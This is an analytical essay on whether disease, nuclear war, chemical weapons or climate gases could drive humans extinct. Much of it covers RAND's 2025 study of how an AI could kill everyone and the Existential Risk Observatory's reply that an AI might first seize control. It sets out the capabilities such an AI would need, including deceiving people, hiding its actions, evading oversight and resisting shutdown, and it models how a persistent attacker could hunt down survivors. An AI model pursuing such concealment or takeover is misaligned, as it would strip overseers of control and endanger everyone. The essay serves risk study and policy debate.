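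Many of the detailed records behind the high figures come from towns, but at least three quarters of people in every region lived in the countryside. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) uses pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands to compare the century before the plague with the century after it. If half the farm workers had died, farmers would have abandoned fields, and the mud of nearby lakes should contain less cereal pollen from the following years. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but held steady or rose in much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia.

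Pollen can't be converted into a number of deaths, and the team had too few suitable samples from the Low Countries and much of England. But the results are hard to reconcile with a death rate of 50 percent everywhere, so the share of Europe's population that died may well have been lower.

The epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas were deadlier. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined published estimates for seven regions and estimated that 60.5 million people lived there in 1492. The middle half of its results ran from 44.8 to 78.2 million. By 1600 about 6 million people were left, a fall of 90 percent. Earlier studies had put the loss between about 40 and 95 percent.

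Most of this uncertainty comes from the starting population. One review put the indigenous population of the Caribbean in 1570 at 22,000. If 4 million people had lived there in 1492, as one reading of a Spanish friar's report implies, the population had fallen by more than 99 percent. Most estimates of the 1492 population are between 300,000 and 500,000, which would make the loss about 93 to 96 percent.

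The 90 percent figure is also a fall in population over a century, when birth rates dropped too, and no single epidemic killed that share of the hemisphere's people. Smallpox killed an estimated 30 to 50 percent of Mexico's people in 1520, and another epidemic there in the 1540s killed perhaps 80 percent. Koch and colleagues think disease caused most of the deaths, but war, slavery and hunger added to them. Even after several unfamiliar diseases and a conquest, the survivors numbered about 1,500 times the working threshold of 4,000.

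Researchers' estimates of the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic still differ by a factor of almost six. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the Accounts*, added up national figures and reached about 50 million, but warned that the true number might be twice as high. Nivel, a Dutch health research institute, estimated 17.5 million in *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018). It compared deaths in 1918 and 1919 with deaths in the surrounding years, using records from 13 countries and British India. Our World in Data puts the lowest estimate at almost 1 percent of the world's population, 50 million deaths at 2.7 percent and 100 million at 5.4 percent.

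The low figure probably misses many deaths in places with poor records. Vital records in Japan suggested between 257,000 and 481,000 deaths, but Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts and found about 2 million. The highest figure, 100 million, is doubtful because it would mean that the whole world did nearly as badly as India, which had one of the worst national tolls, losing about 6 percent of its people on Johnson and Mueller's numbers. Nivel adds that malaria and famine caused some of the Indian deaths.

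The table compares the usual estimates with the others.

| Epidemic | Usual estimate of deaths | Other estimates | Survivors, on the usual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Europe, 1347–1352 | 50 million (half) | As low as a quarter | about 50 million |
| The Americas, 1492–1600 | 54.5 million (90 percent) | 40 to 95 percent | about 6 million |
| Influenza, worldwide, 1918–1920 | 50 million (2.7 percent) | 17.5 to 100 million | about 1.75 billion |

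All of these ranges are wide, but none comes near extinction.

### Why people survived

Some people survive an epidemic because they are already immune, usually from an earlier infection. According to *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, the first measles epidemics killed up to a quarter of the population on some islands, including healthy young adults. Each time measles returned to Fiji, it killed a smaller share of the people who caught it. Citing studies of English and Welsh cities and American army camps, *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* notes that exposure to similar diseases earlier in life may have given the elderly some protection in the 1918 influenza pandemic.

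Immunity doesn't explain all the differences. On isolated islands, measles made so many adults ill at once that few were left to nurse them, and some patients presumably died from lack of water and food. Koch and colleagues describe the same problem in the Americas, where too few healthy people remained to bring in the harvest. They found no evidence that genetic differences affected how severe the epidemics there were.

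An epidemic also needs people to infect. It grows only while each case causes more than one new case on average, which becomes less likely as people die, recover or keep apart. In simple models, the infection disappears once the population becomes sparse enough, and some people are still alive at that point.

People can bring that point closer or push it further away by changing how they behave. In the Americas, people who had no experience of quarantine travelled along trade routes and probably carried disease with them. Izdebski and colleagues recount how Venetian merchants brought plague to Italy in 1347, when they resumed buying grain from the Black Sea after an embargo. The disease hardly spread in north-western Italy, which didn't depend on imported grain.

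### Islands that kept out the 1918 influenza

The clearest evidence about isolation comes from the South Pacific. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) draws on information about border control in 11 territories. Four had strict quarantine, meaning that officials watched everyone aboard a ship for at least a day, and in practice five to seven days, before letting anyone land.

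American Samoa began its quarantine on 23 November 1918 and had no influenza while the quarantine lasted. The disease arrived in 1920, and officials recorded no deaths from it among about 8,000 people. In neighbouring Western Samoa, the pandemic killed 19 to 22 percent of the population, the highest share recorded for any country or territory. Food shortages and a lack of medical help added to the deaths there.

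| Territory | Strict quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Yes | 0 recorded |
| Tasmania | Yes | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Yes | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Yes | under 10 |
| New Zealand | No | 7.4 |
| Fiji | No | 52 |
| Tahiti | No | 190 |
| Western Samoa | No | 220 |

Fiji and Tahiti had partial quarantines but let passengers without symptoms go ashore. New Zealand had no systematic border control and did about as well as New Caledonia, so quarantine can't be the whole explanation. The territories also differed in wealth, crowding and earlier exposure to influenza, and McLeod and colleagues lacked the data to separate these effects.

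The quarantines mostly delayed influenza. It reached mainland Australia in early January 1919, Tasmania that August and New Caledonia in 1921. By 1922, the only places in the South Pacific with no reported cases were Fiji's remote Lau and Yasawa islands. The delayed outbreaks were less deadly. Nobody knows why, although the virus may have become milder. If a disease stayed just as lethal, a delay would save an island only if people elsewhere found a treatment, or the disease died out elsewhere, before it reached the island.

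These islands also had advantages that most places lacked. *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from 1918, reports that most countries' maritime quarantines failed, either because the virus was already ashore or because infected people without symptoms got through. Long voyages helped the Pacific, since an outbreak aboard had often ended before the ship reached port, as *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* points out. By 2009 commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* concludes that air travel had made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them.

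Air travel makes it more likely that a disease will arrive unexpectedly, but an island with one airport can close it once people know about the danger. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* describes border control as one of the best options for such places. However, isolated people who have avoided a disease for years may have little immunity when it arrives.

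American Samoa alone had twice the working threshold of 4,000 people. To threaten the species, a natural disease would therefore have to get through every quarantine and reach every remote settlement, or leave too few people alive in all the places it reached. Quarantine would be much less useful against an enemy that sent drones after the survivors, as in *AI 2027*.

### Animals that disease has driven to extinction

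But disease has wiped out some animal species. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a count that attributed 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions, just under 4 percent, to infectious disease. They think the true share is higher, because a disease is hard to identify once its host is extinct.

The worst known case is a fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. Traders in live amphibians spread it around the world during the past century, and McCallum and colleagues blame it for more than 70 extinctions. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, were more cautious about blaming disease for amphibian extinctions, because pollution and habitat loss were harming amphibians at the same time.

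The best evidence that disease can drive a mammal species extinct comes from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, which had two native species of rat. Black rats came ashore from ships in 1899, and by 1908 both native species seemed to be extinct. A parasitologist who visited in between saw sick rats, normally nocturnal, wandering about in daylight. A century later, researchers tested museum specimens for a parasite that black rats carry. They found it in native rats collected after 1899, but in none collected earlier. MacPhee and Greenwood knew of no other mammal extinction with good evidence that disease was the main cause.

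At least 12 species of land bird in Hawaii disappeared around 1900, about when scientists first detected bird malaria there. Several of the surviving species live only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for mosquitoes to transmit the disease, so the mountains protect them much as quarantine protects an island.

The species that died out tended to have small populations, often on a single island, and no previous exposure to the disease. Many also lived alongside another species that could carry the infection without dying of it. Black rats were the carriers on Christmas Island, and tadpoles and hardier frogs carry the fungus. Such carriers keep an infection going after its victims become rare, when an epidemic would usually fade.

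Humans share some of these weaknesses. Nobody has immunity to an entirely new disease, and plague has carriers in wild rodents, which is partly why it kept returning after the Black Death. But 8.2 billion people in every climate are much harder to eliminate than the rats of one island, and people can close ports to slow the spread of a disease. MacPhee and Greenwood thought that a single outbreak could end a species only under the most extreme conditions. They expected that a very lethal disease would normally run out of hosts and leave a few scattered or immune survivors. They thought extinction was more likely after repeated outbreaks had made the population so small that chance events could wipe it out.

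### Natural history and engineered disease

The human species has survived every natural disease so far, and this says something about the odds. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were the same each year, at a probability p, the chance of lasting that long would be

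(1 − p)^200,000.

If p is 1 in 14,000, this is less than one in a million, so the real risk from natural causes is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000. If p is 1 in 87,000, it is about 10 percent, so they say only that the real risk is likely to be lower than 1 in 87,000.

These limits cover all natural risks, including disease, asteroids and volcanoes. They are less secure for natural disease today than for the others, because for most of those 200,000 years people lived in small groups without ships or aircraft to carry infections between them. A selection effect also complicates the argument, since only a species that has survived can examine its own record. Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the argument.

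The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three, had already explained why the same reasoning doesn't extend to dangers that people create. In a talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?* (2015), he put the natural risk at less than 1 percent a century and probably less than 0.1 percent. He thought it very difficult to set an upper or lower limit on human-made risks, though he argued that they were currently at least ten times as large. His point was about human-made risks in general, but it applies especially to engineered disease. Nobody is known to have released an engineered disease in an attempt to kill everyone, so there is no record of failed attempts from which to estimate the risk.

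The reasons people survived past epidemics don't all apply equally well to designed diseases. Natural diseases can leave survivors immune, and very lethal outbreaks tend to burn out, but a designed disease might not follow these patterns. Isolation depends less on a disease's origin, since an infection can't harm people on an island it never reaches. But American Samoa kept influenza out in 1918, when no one was trying to bring it in. Natural history is therefore weak evidence against the judgment of Vermeer's team at RAND that a pandemic is a plausible extinction threat. It is equally weak evidence for that judgment, because by Ord's argument the natural record sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk from engineered disease.

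### Chemical weapons

Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War, mainly chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas. *Chemical Weapons*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), puts the deaths at nearly 100,000. History News Network's *When chemical weapons killed 90,000* puts them at 90,000, out of perhaps a million people killed or injured by gas, and concludes that the weapons brought little overall military advantage. Even on Nivel's low estimate, the influenza that followed killed almost 200 times as many people as gas did.

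Epidemics differ from chemical weapons mostly because pathogens reproduce. A virus multiplies in each person it infects, so a single case can lead to millions. The amount of gas in a chemical attack is fixed at release, and the gas becomes less dangerous as it drifts and mixes with clean air. Killing people in the next valley, or people who move in after the gas has cleared, would take another attack.

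Troops also learned to protect themselves. At Ypres in 1915 British soldiers had no gas masks, and chlorine killed more than 1,100 of them. By 1917 masks had made chlorine much less effective, although mustard gas, which burns the skin, was harder to guard against.

Chemical weapons could do more harm than the wartime figures suggest, because most of the victims were soldiers, many of them with masks, and a city of unprepared civilians would be more vulnerable. But an attacker would have to repeat the attack in every city and village. To kill 8.2 billion people, chemical weapons would have to cause about 90,000 times as many deaths as they did in the First World War.

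## RAND's analysis of whether an AI could kill everyone

We can learn little about a deliberate attacker from past epidemics. Researchers at the RAND Corporation instead worked out what an attacker would have to do, and Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report at length, and Vermeer summarised it in an article for Scientific American.

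Vermeer was sceptical at first. Hundreds of AI researchers had signed a statement that placed the danger of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he found those two dangers more tangible. He also doubted that forecasting the probability of extinction helped governments much. So his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to describe how AI could kill everyone, without estimating how likely this was.

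### The hypothesis and the method

The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". One convincing scenario would refute this, but no number of unconvincing ones could prove it, since somebody might still think of a convincing one. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because even a scenario with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone would not be conclusive.

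The researchers examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often describe as threats to human survival. For each, they looked at how an AI might exploit it and what obstacles the AI would face. They counted the AI as successful only if every human being died.

RAND's researchers deliberately set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone, so much of their analysis applies equally to a human group with the same aim and tools. Nobody can turn their results into a probability of extinction, because that probability also depends on how often an AI would try.

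### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer's team considered three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in its decisions about nuclear weapons. AI could deceive the people who make those decisions with false technical data or propaganda about an enemy. Or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. The team took the last two seriously, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a critical response from a group that works on threats to humanity's survival.

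The weapons would have the same physical effects no matter how the war started. Vermeer concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. He argued that people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to hit them all, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. He also argued that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, even if the AI chose targets with the most fuel to burn.

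The last reason is weaker than it looks. Steven Starr made the same comparison in his article for the Federation of American Scientists, but he expected nuclear winter to cause a mass extinction similar to the dinosaurs'. Neither use establishes how much soot people could survive. A war could produce less soot than the meteor and still produce enough to kill everyone, but people, unlike dinosaurs, can store grain and light fires. The food studies are better evidence, because even in their worst case more than a billion people would have something to eat.

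Vermeer's conclusion also depends on which weapons exist. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, said in a panel discussion covered by The Debrief that today's weapons could probably not cause human extinction, but that a country could probably build an arsenal that plausibly would if it really wanted to. An AI that controlled a country's industry for decades might not be limited to the weapons governments have chosen to build.

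### Disease

The team was much less confident about disease. Vermeer wrote that someone could probably design an attack using a disease that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, far more than he thought the species needed to recover.

The main obstacle to killing everyone with a disease is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood that it threatened the whole species. Isolation stops the ordinary contact through which a disease spreads. To infect these communities anyway, or kill them in some other way, an attacker would need to know where they were and have some means of reaching each one.

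The researchers wrote that they couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Academic work on extinction often ends this way. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the possible causes, also concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out. The phrase could describe a chance of one in ten or one in a million. In RAND's case, it mostly reflects uncertainty about the last surviving communities. The researchers could describe what an attacker would have to do to reach them, but couldn't measure how often the attacker would succeed.

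### Heating the planet

The third scenario goes beyond weapons of mass destruction. Vermeer's team thought people would survive ordinary climate change, even if AI made it worse, because they could move to places that remained habitable, including the polar regions. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could in principle make the whole Earth too hot for human life.

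Isolation would not protect people from this. A remote island can keep out a ship with sick passengers, but it shares its air with everyone else. People might survive for a while in cooled shelters, but they would have to keep the cooling running for centuries. The attacker wouldn't have to find anyone, because the heat would reach people wherever they were, as the fallout does in *On the Beach*.

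The researchers called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. The scenario is therefore a clearer counterexample to the claim that nothing could kill everyone than to the team's own hypothesis about AI. It also fits the argument that an exterminator would need more than existing weapons.

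The main difficulty would be keeping the project secret. Somebody would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale without governments, inspectors or workers realising what the output was for. International monitors also watch for such gases. People might have years to notice a project of this size and shut it down, much longer than they would have to respond to a disease or a missile. If they didn't stop it, by Vermeer's estimate, the gases would kill everyone.

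The three findings differ so much that any single summary of them will mislead. Vermeer told readers that killing everyone would be very hard, though not completely impossible. The Existential Risk Observatory took the team to have found extinction highly unlikely by all three routes. That summary fits the nuclear finding fairly well but not the other two, because the team left the likelihood of extinction by disease open and accepted that extreme heating would be a real threat if anyone managed to cause it.

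### Several disasters and the same survivors

The RAND researchers thought that a capable attacker might use more than one method. They pointed out that a disease wouldn't have to be as lethal if another weapon then struck the places where many survivors lived.

Multiplying the death rates of two disasters assumes that the second would kill the same share of the survivors as of the whole population. But the survivors wouldn't be a random sample of humanity, because many would be alive only because they lived somewhere remote, and that would often protect them from the second disaster too.

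Suppose that 1 percent of humanity, or 82 million people, live in isolated places, and that two disasters occur, one after the other. Each kills 10 percent of the isolated people and 99.9 percent of everybody else. The first disaster kills 99 percent of humanity, and 90 percent of the survivors are people from isolated places. The second therefore kills only 19 percent of the people still alive.

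| Number of disasters | Survivors if each kills 99 percent of those left | Survivors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 million | 82 million |
| 2 | 820,000 | 66 million |
| 3 | 8,200 | 60 million |

After three disasters, the example has about 7,000 times as many survivors as multiplication would give. The figures are invented, but islands in the South Pacific are a real example of the overlap. They appear both in studies of where people could eat during a nuclear winter and in the record of places that kept out the 1918 influenza.

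The correct calculation multiplies the share of people who survive the first disaster by the share *of those survivors* who survive the second:

P(survive both) = P(survive A) × P(survive B, given survival of A).

The last term can also be lower than a separate estimate for the second disaster would suggest, because survivors of the first may be hungry, injured or without medicine. The RAND researchers warned that even a population large enough to recover might face a high risk of extinction because it would be so vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Small groups of people survived for most of prehistory, which is some evidence against a high risk. But they knew how to live without modern farming, which most survivors today would have to learn.

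An attacker who chose its methods carefully could leave far fewer survivors. If one disaster killed everyone except an isolated 1 percent of people, and another killed only that 1 percent, nobody would be left, even though the second disaster alone would barely change the world's population. Judging a combined attack therefore requires knowing who would survive each weapon and whether anything would protect them from the next, as well as how many would survive.

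### The four capabilities

Vermeer's team identified four things that an AI would need in order to exterminate humanity.

1. It would need the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching missiles or the factories that make chemicals.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
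4. It would need to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He also thought that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have seen systems that can scheme and deceive.

The first capability is a condition for extinction rather than a judgment about what an AI would want, which the team had said it wouldn't make. The researchers wrote that extinction wasn't plausible in their three scenarios unless somebody intended it, because a war or an epidemic that nobody was directing would stop before it reached the last survivors. They also thought that nobody could accidentally heat the planet enough to kill everyone, since that would require deliberate concealment.

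The conclusion that extinction requires intent is sound for the three scenarios, but they can't establish that it always holds. In the story of Sable, the AI's machines produce so much waste heat that the oceans boil, and people would die whether or not Sable wanted them to. Such machines don't exist, and RAND's team had reason to concentrate on dangers that physicists and biologists already understand.

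The second and third capabilities partly substitute for each other, since an AI with more robots would need less human help. The RAND researchers thought an attack using disease would require either human assistance or robots able to do many kinds of physical work. The Observatory replied that an AI could steal money and hire people, or use social media to change people's beliefs. Hired helpers would make an attack easier to start, but they would also know something about it, might talk, and would presumably stop working once they realised that the plan would kill them too.

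Current AI systems seem to lack at least some of these capabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, judged AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, according to Axios, AI systems would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, accessing systems in the physical world and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously.

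Most of the abilities on that list depend on software, and they correspond roughly to RAND's second and third capabilities. None of them would keep a power station running after its engineers had died. An AI could become very good at deception and still be unable to kill everyone, because the fourth capability depends on how much of the world's physical work machines can do.

The fourth capability, survival without human maintainers, isn't equally important in every scenario. According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers' minimum requirements for the heating scenario were the objective, large-scale chemical manufacturing and concealment. The fourth capability isn't included, which makes sense because gases that stay in the air for centuries would go on heating the Earth after the AI had stopped working. After an epidemic that left isolated communities alive, the AI would have to take further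 action to kill the survivors. Vermeer's statement that an AI would need all four capabilities therefore seems too strong for the heating scenario, although the AI would still have to keep the factories running until they had made enough gas.

### Why destroying industry would harm the machines

The fourth capability addresses the problem that Gwern's readers had raised about Clippy, which would still need people to keep its computers supplied and repaired. The RAND researchers wrote that if an AI killed enough people, the infrastructure it currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

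Sable chooses disease partly to preserve its technology, but a disease still kills the people who know how to run the machines. Whether it used disease or nuclear weapons, an AI would start its campaign against the survivors with the working machines it already had.

Chips might be a bigger problem for the AI than electricity. Solar panels can last for decades, and a few roofs' worth could power a small group of computers. Chips are much harder to replace because the factories that make them use extremely precise equipment and very pure materials from suppliers in many countries, and a breakdown at one supplier can stop production elsewhere.

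At first, the machines could salvage parts from the warehouses full of computers, vehicles and tools that a dead civilization would leave behind. An AI could also use older or slower ways of making chips, since it wouldn't have to compete on price. Human industry is complicated partly because companies want to make billions of chips cheaply, so its complexity doesn't prove that simpler methods are impossible.

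What the machines could build from salvage would depend on how many robots they started with. A single robot building another from scrap would wear out while doing so, and one bad breakdown could end the project. A thousand robots could repair one another and specialise. This gives an AI another reason to wait, as Consensus-1 does, until machines can run the economy by themselves. While it waits, however, people could still bomb its data centres or cut off its electricity.

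This dependence gives an AI that wants to keep operating a reason not to attack people, though an AI might misjudge its needs or not care what happened to it. The dependence also limits what any AI could do, whatever its motives, because an AI that had stopped working couldn't find and kill survivors.

Both kinds of protection will weaken if robots become common. Another RAND paper, on the convergence of robotics and advanced AI, raises the possibility that millions of robots could be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. According to the paper, the benefits of robots are likely to outweigh the risks in most settings, and existing good practice for securing such machines could reduce the danger. But if power stations and factories needed no human workers, the best reason to think that an AI couldn't manage without people would no longer hold.

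### A disaster that stops and an opponent that doesn't

The Existential Risk Observatory had a more basic objection, arguing that RAND had asked how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, when an AI could take control first and kill people later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless.

The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about one in 8,000. The country then surrendered. The example understates the force needed, because a German army had already invaded and more bombing might have followed. But the Observatory was surely right that defeating a population requires far fewer deaths than exterminating it.

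Once an AI, or a group of people led by one, had control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". It could kill most people, look for the rest, and try again when something failed, so it wouldn't need a disease that killed 99.99999 percent of people in one outbreak.

This changes how the number of survivors bears on extinction. After a single disaster, the question is whether enough people are left to recover, and 820,000 is plenty. With an opponent still hunting them, survival depends on whether the opponent kills people faster than the population can replace them. If a share *h* of the survivors is killed each year, and the population would otherwise grow by a share *g*, then an initial population N₀ becomes

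N = N₀ × [(1 + g)(1 − h)]ᵗ

after *t* years. The table starts with 820,000 people, the number left by a disaster that kills 99.99 percent of humanity, and gives the time it would take to reduce them to the working threshold of 4,000.

| Survivors killed each year | Population otherwise steady | Population otherwise growing by 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 530 years | Never: the population grows |
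| 5 percent | about 104 years | about 169 years |
| 10 percent | about 51 years | about 62 years |
| 50 percent | about 8 years | about 8 years |

If the attacker kills 10 percent of an otherwise steady population each year, starting with 82 million survivors instead of 820,000 delays extinction by only about 44 years. A survival rate that sounds reassuring after a war or an epidemic may therefore mean little if the attacker is still active.

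A persistent attacker could still fail. If the population could otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, the attacker would have to kill just under 2 percent of it each year merely to stop it growing. The formula assumes a constant rate of killing, which favours the attacker, because the people who are easiest to find would probably die first and the rest would learn to hide.

### Replies to the objection

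A reader complained that the Observatory's post had unfairly changed the question. The reader said that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that might cause extinction, and that losing control of AI wouldn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The reader also asked for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had overlooked. Someone replied that whoever controls a population can order some of its members to kill the others, or give them a false reason to build weapons, and that many historical genocides had needed little technology.

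This reply is convincing about what an AI in control could do, but it assumes the takeover that it should explain. If an AI already governs the world, commands its police and armies, and can't be stopped, it has most of what RAND's second and third capabilities describe. The hard part is explaining how it got there, including why governments with nuclear weapons gave up, why no rival AI interfered, and who kept the electricity on during the struggle. The fall of one small country to a powerful neighbour doesn't answer those questions for the whole world.

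RAND's team also partly recognized the difference between a disaster and an opponent. It included the fourth capability because an AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed, but it treated such action as the last stage of an attack that had begun with mass killing. The Observatory put control first, which would let the AI keep people alive and working until it no longer needed them. That order, the best part of the objection, largely avoids the problem of industrial dependence.

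Control of the world also gives an AI less reason to kill anyone. People who can't resist are no threat, and an AI that already had everything it wanted might leave them alone, as U3 does in Clymer's scenario. The Observatory accepted this when it wrote that an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired". This hardly matters for RAND's question, which was only whether an AI could succeed. An AI with secure and lasting control of the world, and machines to do its work, probably could. How likely people are to lose control in that way is a separate question, and knowing that a nuclear war would leave survivors doesn't help answer it.

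Other RAND researchers have studied loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger safety cultures and systems that are secure by design. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior officials advising the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's account, AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems in the scenario. One of the main needs that emerged was to work out who was responsible for the attack.

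That finding bears on the third capability. An AI might not have to stay hidden until everyone was dead if it could keep governments unsure whether they were fighting a machine, a foreign state or a group of criminals while it gained control of more systems. But an exercise shows only how its participants reacted to a situation that its designers set up, not whether a real AI could create that situation.

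The Observatory also criticised RAND's team for trying to predict what a much more intelligent machine would do, and for giving no reason why an AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate. This criticism is fair, and it is why three scenarios could never prove the team's hypothesis. But the same uncertainty makes the Observatory's confidence hard to justify, since nobody can be sure that an AI would find a method that worked if nobody can predict which methods it would find. The Observatory conceded that calculation could do little to prove or disprove a takeover, and that much depends on whether a given scenario seems plausible.

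Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on a popular interview podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction risk seldom disagreed about present facts, and mostly disagreed about what would happen in future and what would cause it. RAND's team and the Observatory similarly agree that killing everyone at once would be difficult, but differ over whether an AI would have to do so.

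Vermeer and the Observatory also disagree about policy. Vermeer opposed halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He recommended fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The first three would also reduce the danger from human attackers, so they make sense even if no AI tries to harm anyone. But they would do little against an AI that already had control, since it could presumably ignore the restrictions and switch off the monitoring. The Observatory thought Vermeer was proposing to wait and see, which it considered irresponsible.

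## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Vermeer's team at RAND gave no probability of extinction, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked experts and experienced forecasters for one. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022.

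### The tournament of 2022

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 were experts in subjects such as nuclear weapons and AI. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them into teams, where they could read one another's arguments, try to persuade one another and revise their forecasts. The organisers also offered prizes for good arguments.

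Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest.

A "catastrophe" meant that a given cause killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant that it killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. This definition is looser than strict extinction but close to the working threshold of 4,000. The table gives the median probabilities by 2100.

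| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts in the nuclear and AI rows are specialists in those subjects. There were only 13 nuclear specialists and about 30 AI specialists, so replacing a few of them could have changed the medians. The Institute asked its questions about pathogens only in a separate survey afterwards, because its funders worried that the questions might spread dangerous information. The Institute, and Rose Hadshar in an overview of the AI forecasts, give only the superforecasters' answers to the pathogen questions.

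### From catastrophe to extinction

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about 54 times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons, so they expected roughly one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, Q, the chance of avoiding extinction once the disaster has happened, is therefore about 98 percent. The same calculation gives very different results for the other causes.

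| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophes that end in extinction | Experts: catastrophes that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1 in 560 | – |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 in 80 | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 54 | 1 in 15 |
| AI | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |

These figures are rough, because dividing one group median by another doesn't give the ratio a typical member had in mind, but the differences are large. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that participants gave AI the highest chance of causing extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

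The nuclear specialists thought a catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction more than seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Some also distrusted the research because many of the scientists who did it had campaigned for arms control, though one team admitted that the scientists might have started campaigning because their results were frightening.

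Participants who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly strike the northern hemisphere, and that nobody was likely to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. They also seem to have expected people to survive a terrible famine. Bridget Williams, who analysed some of the tournament's other questions with the Institute, reports that both groups put the chance that world crop production would fall by at least 70 percent within three years, at some point by 2100, at about 6 percent. Most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. Superforecasters therefore considered such a harvest failure about 80 times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons.

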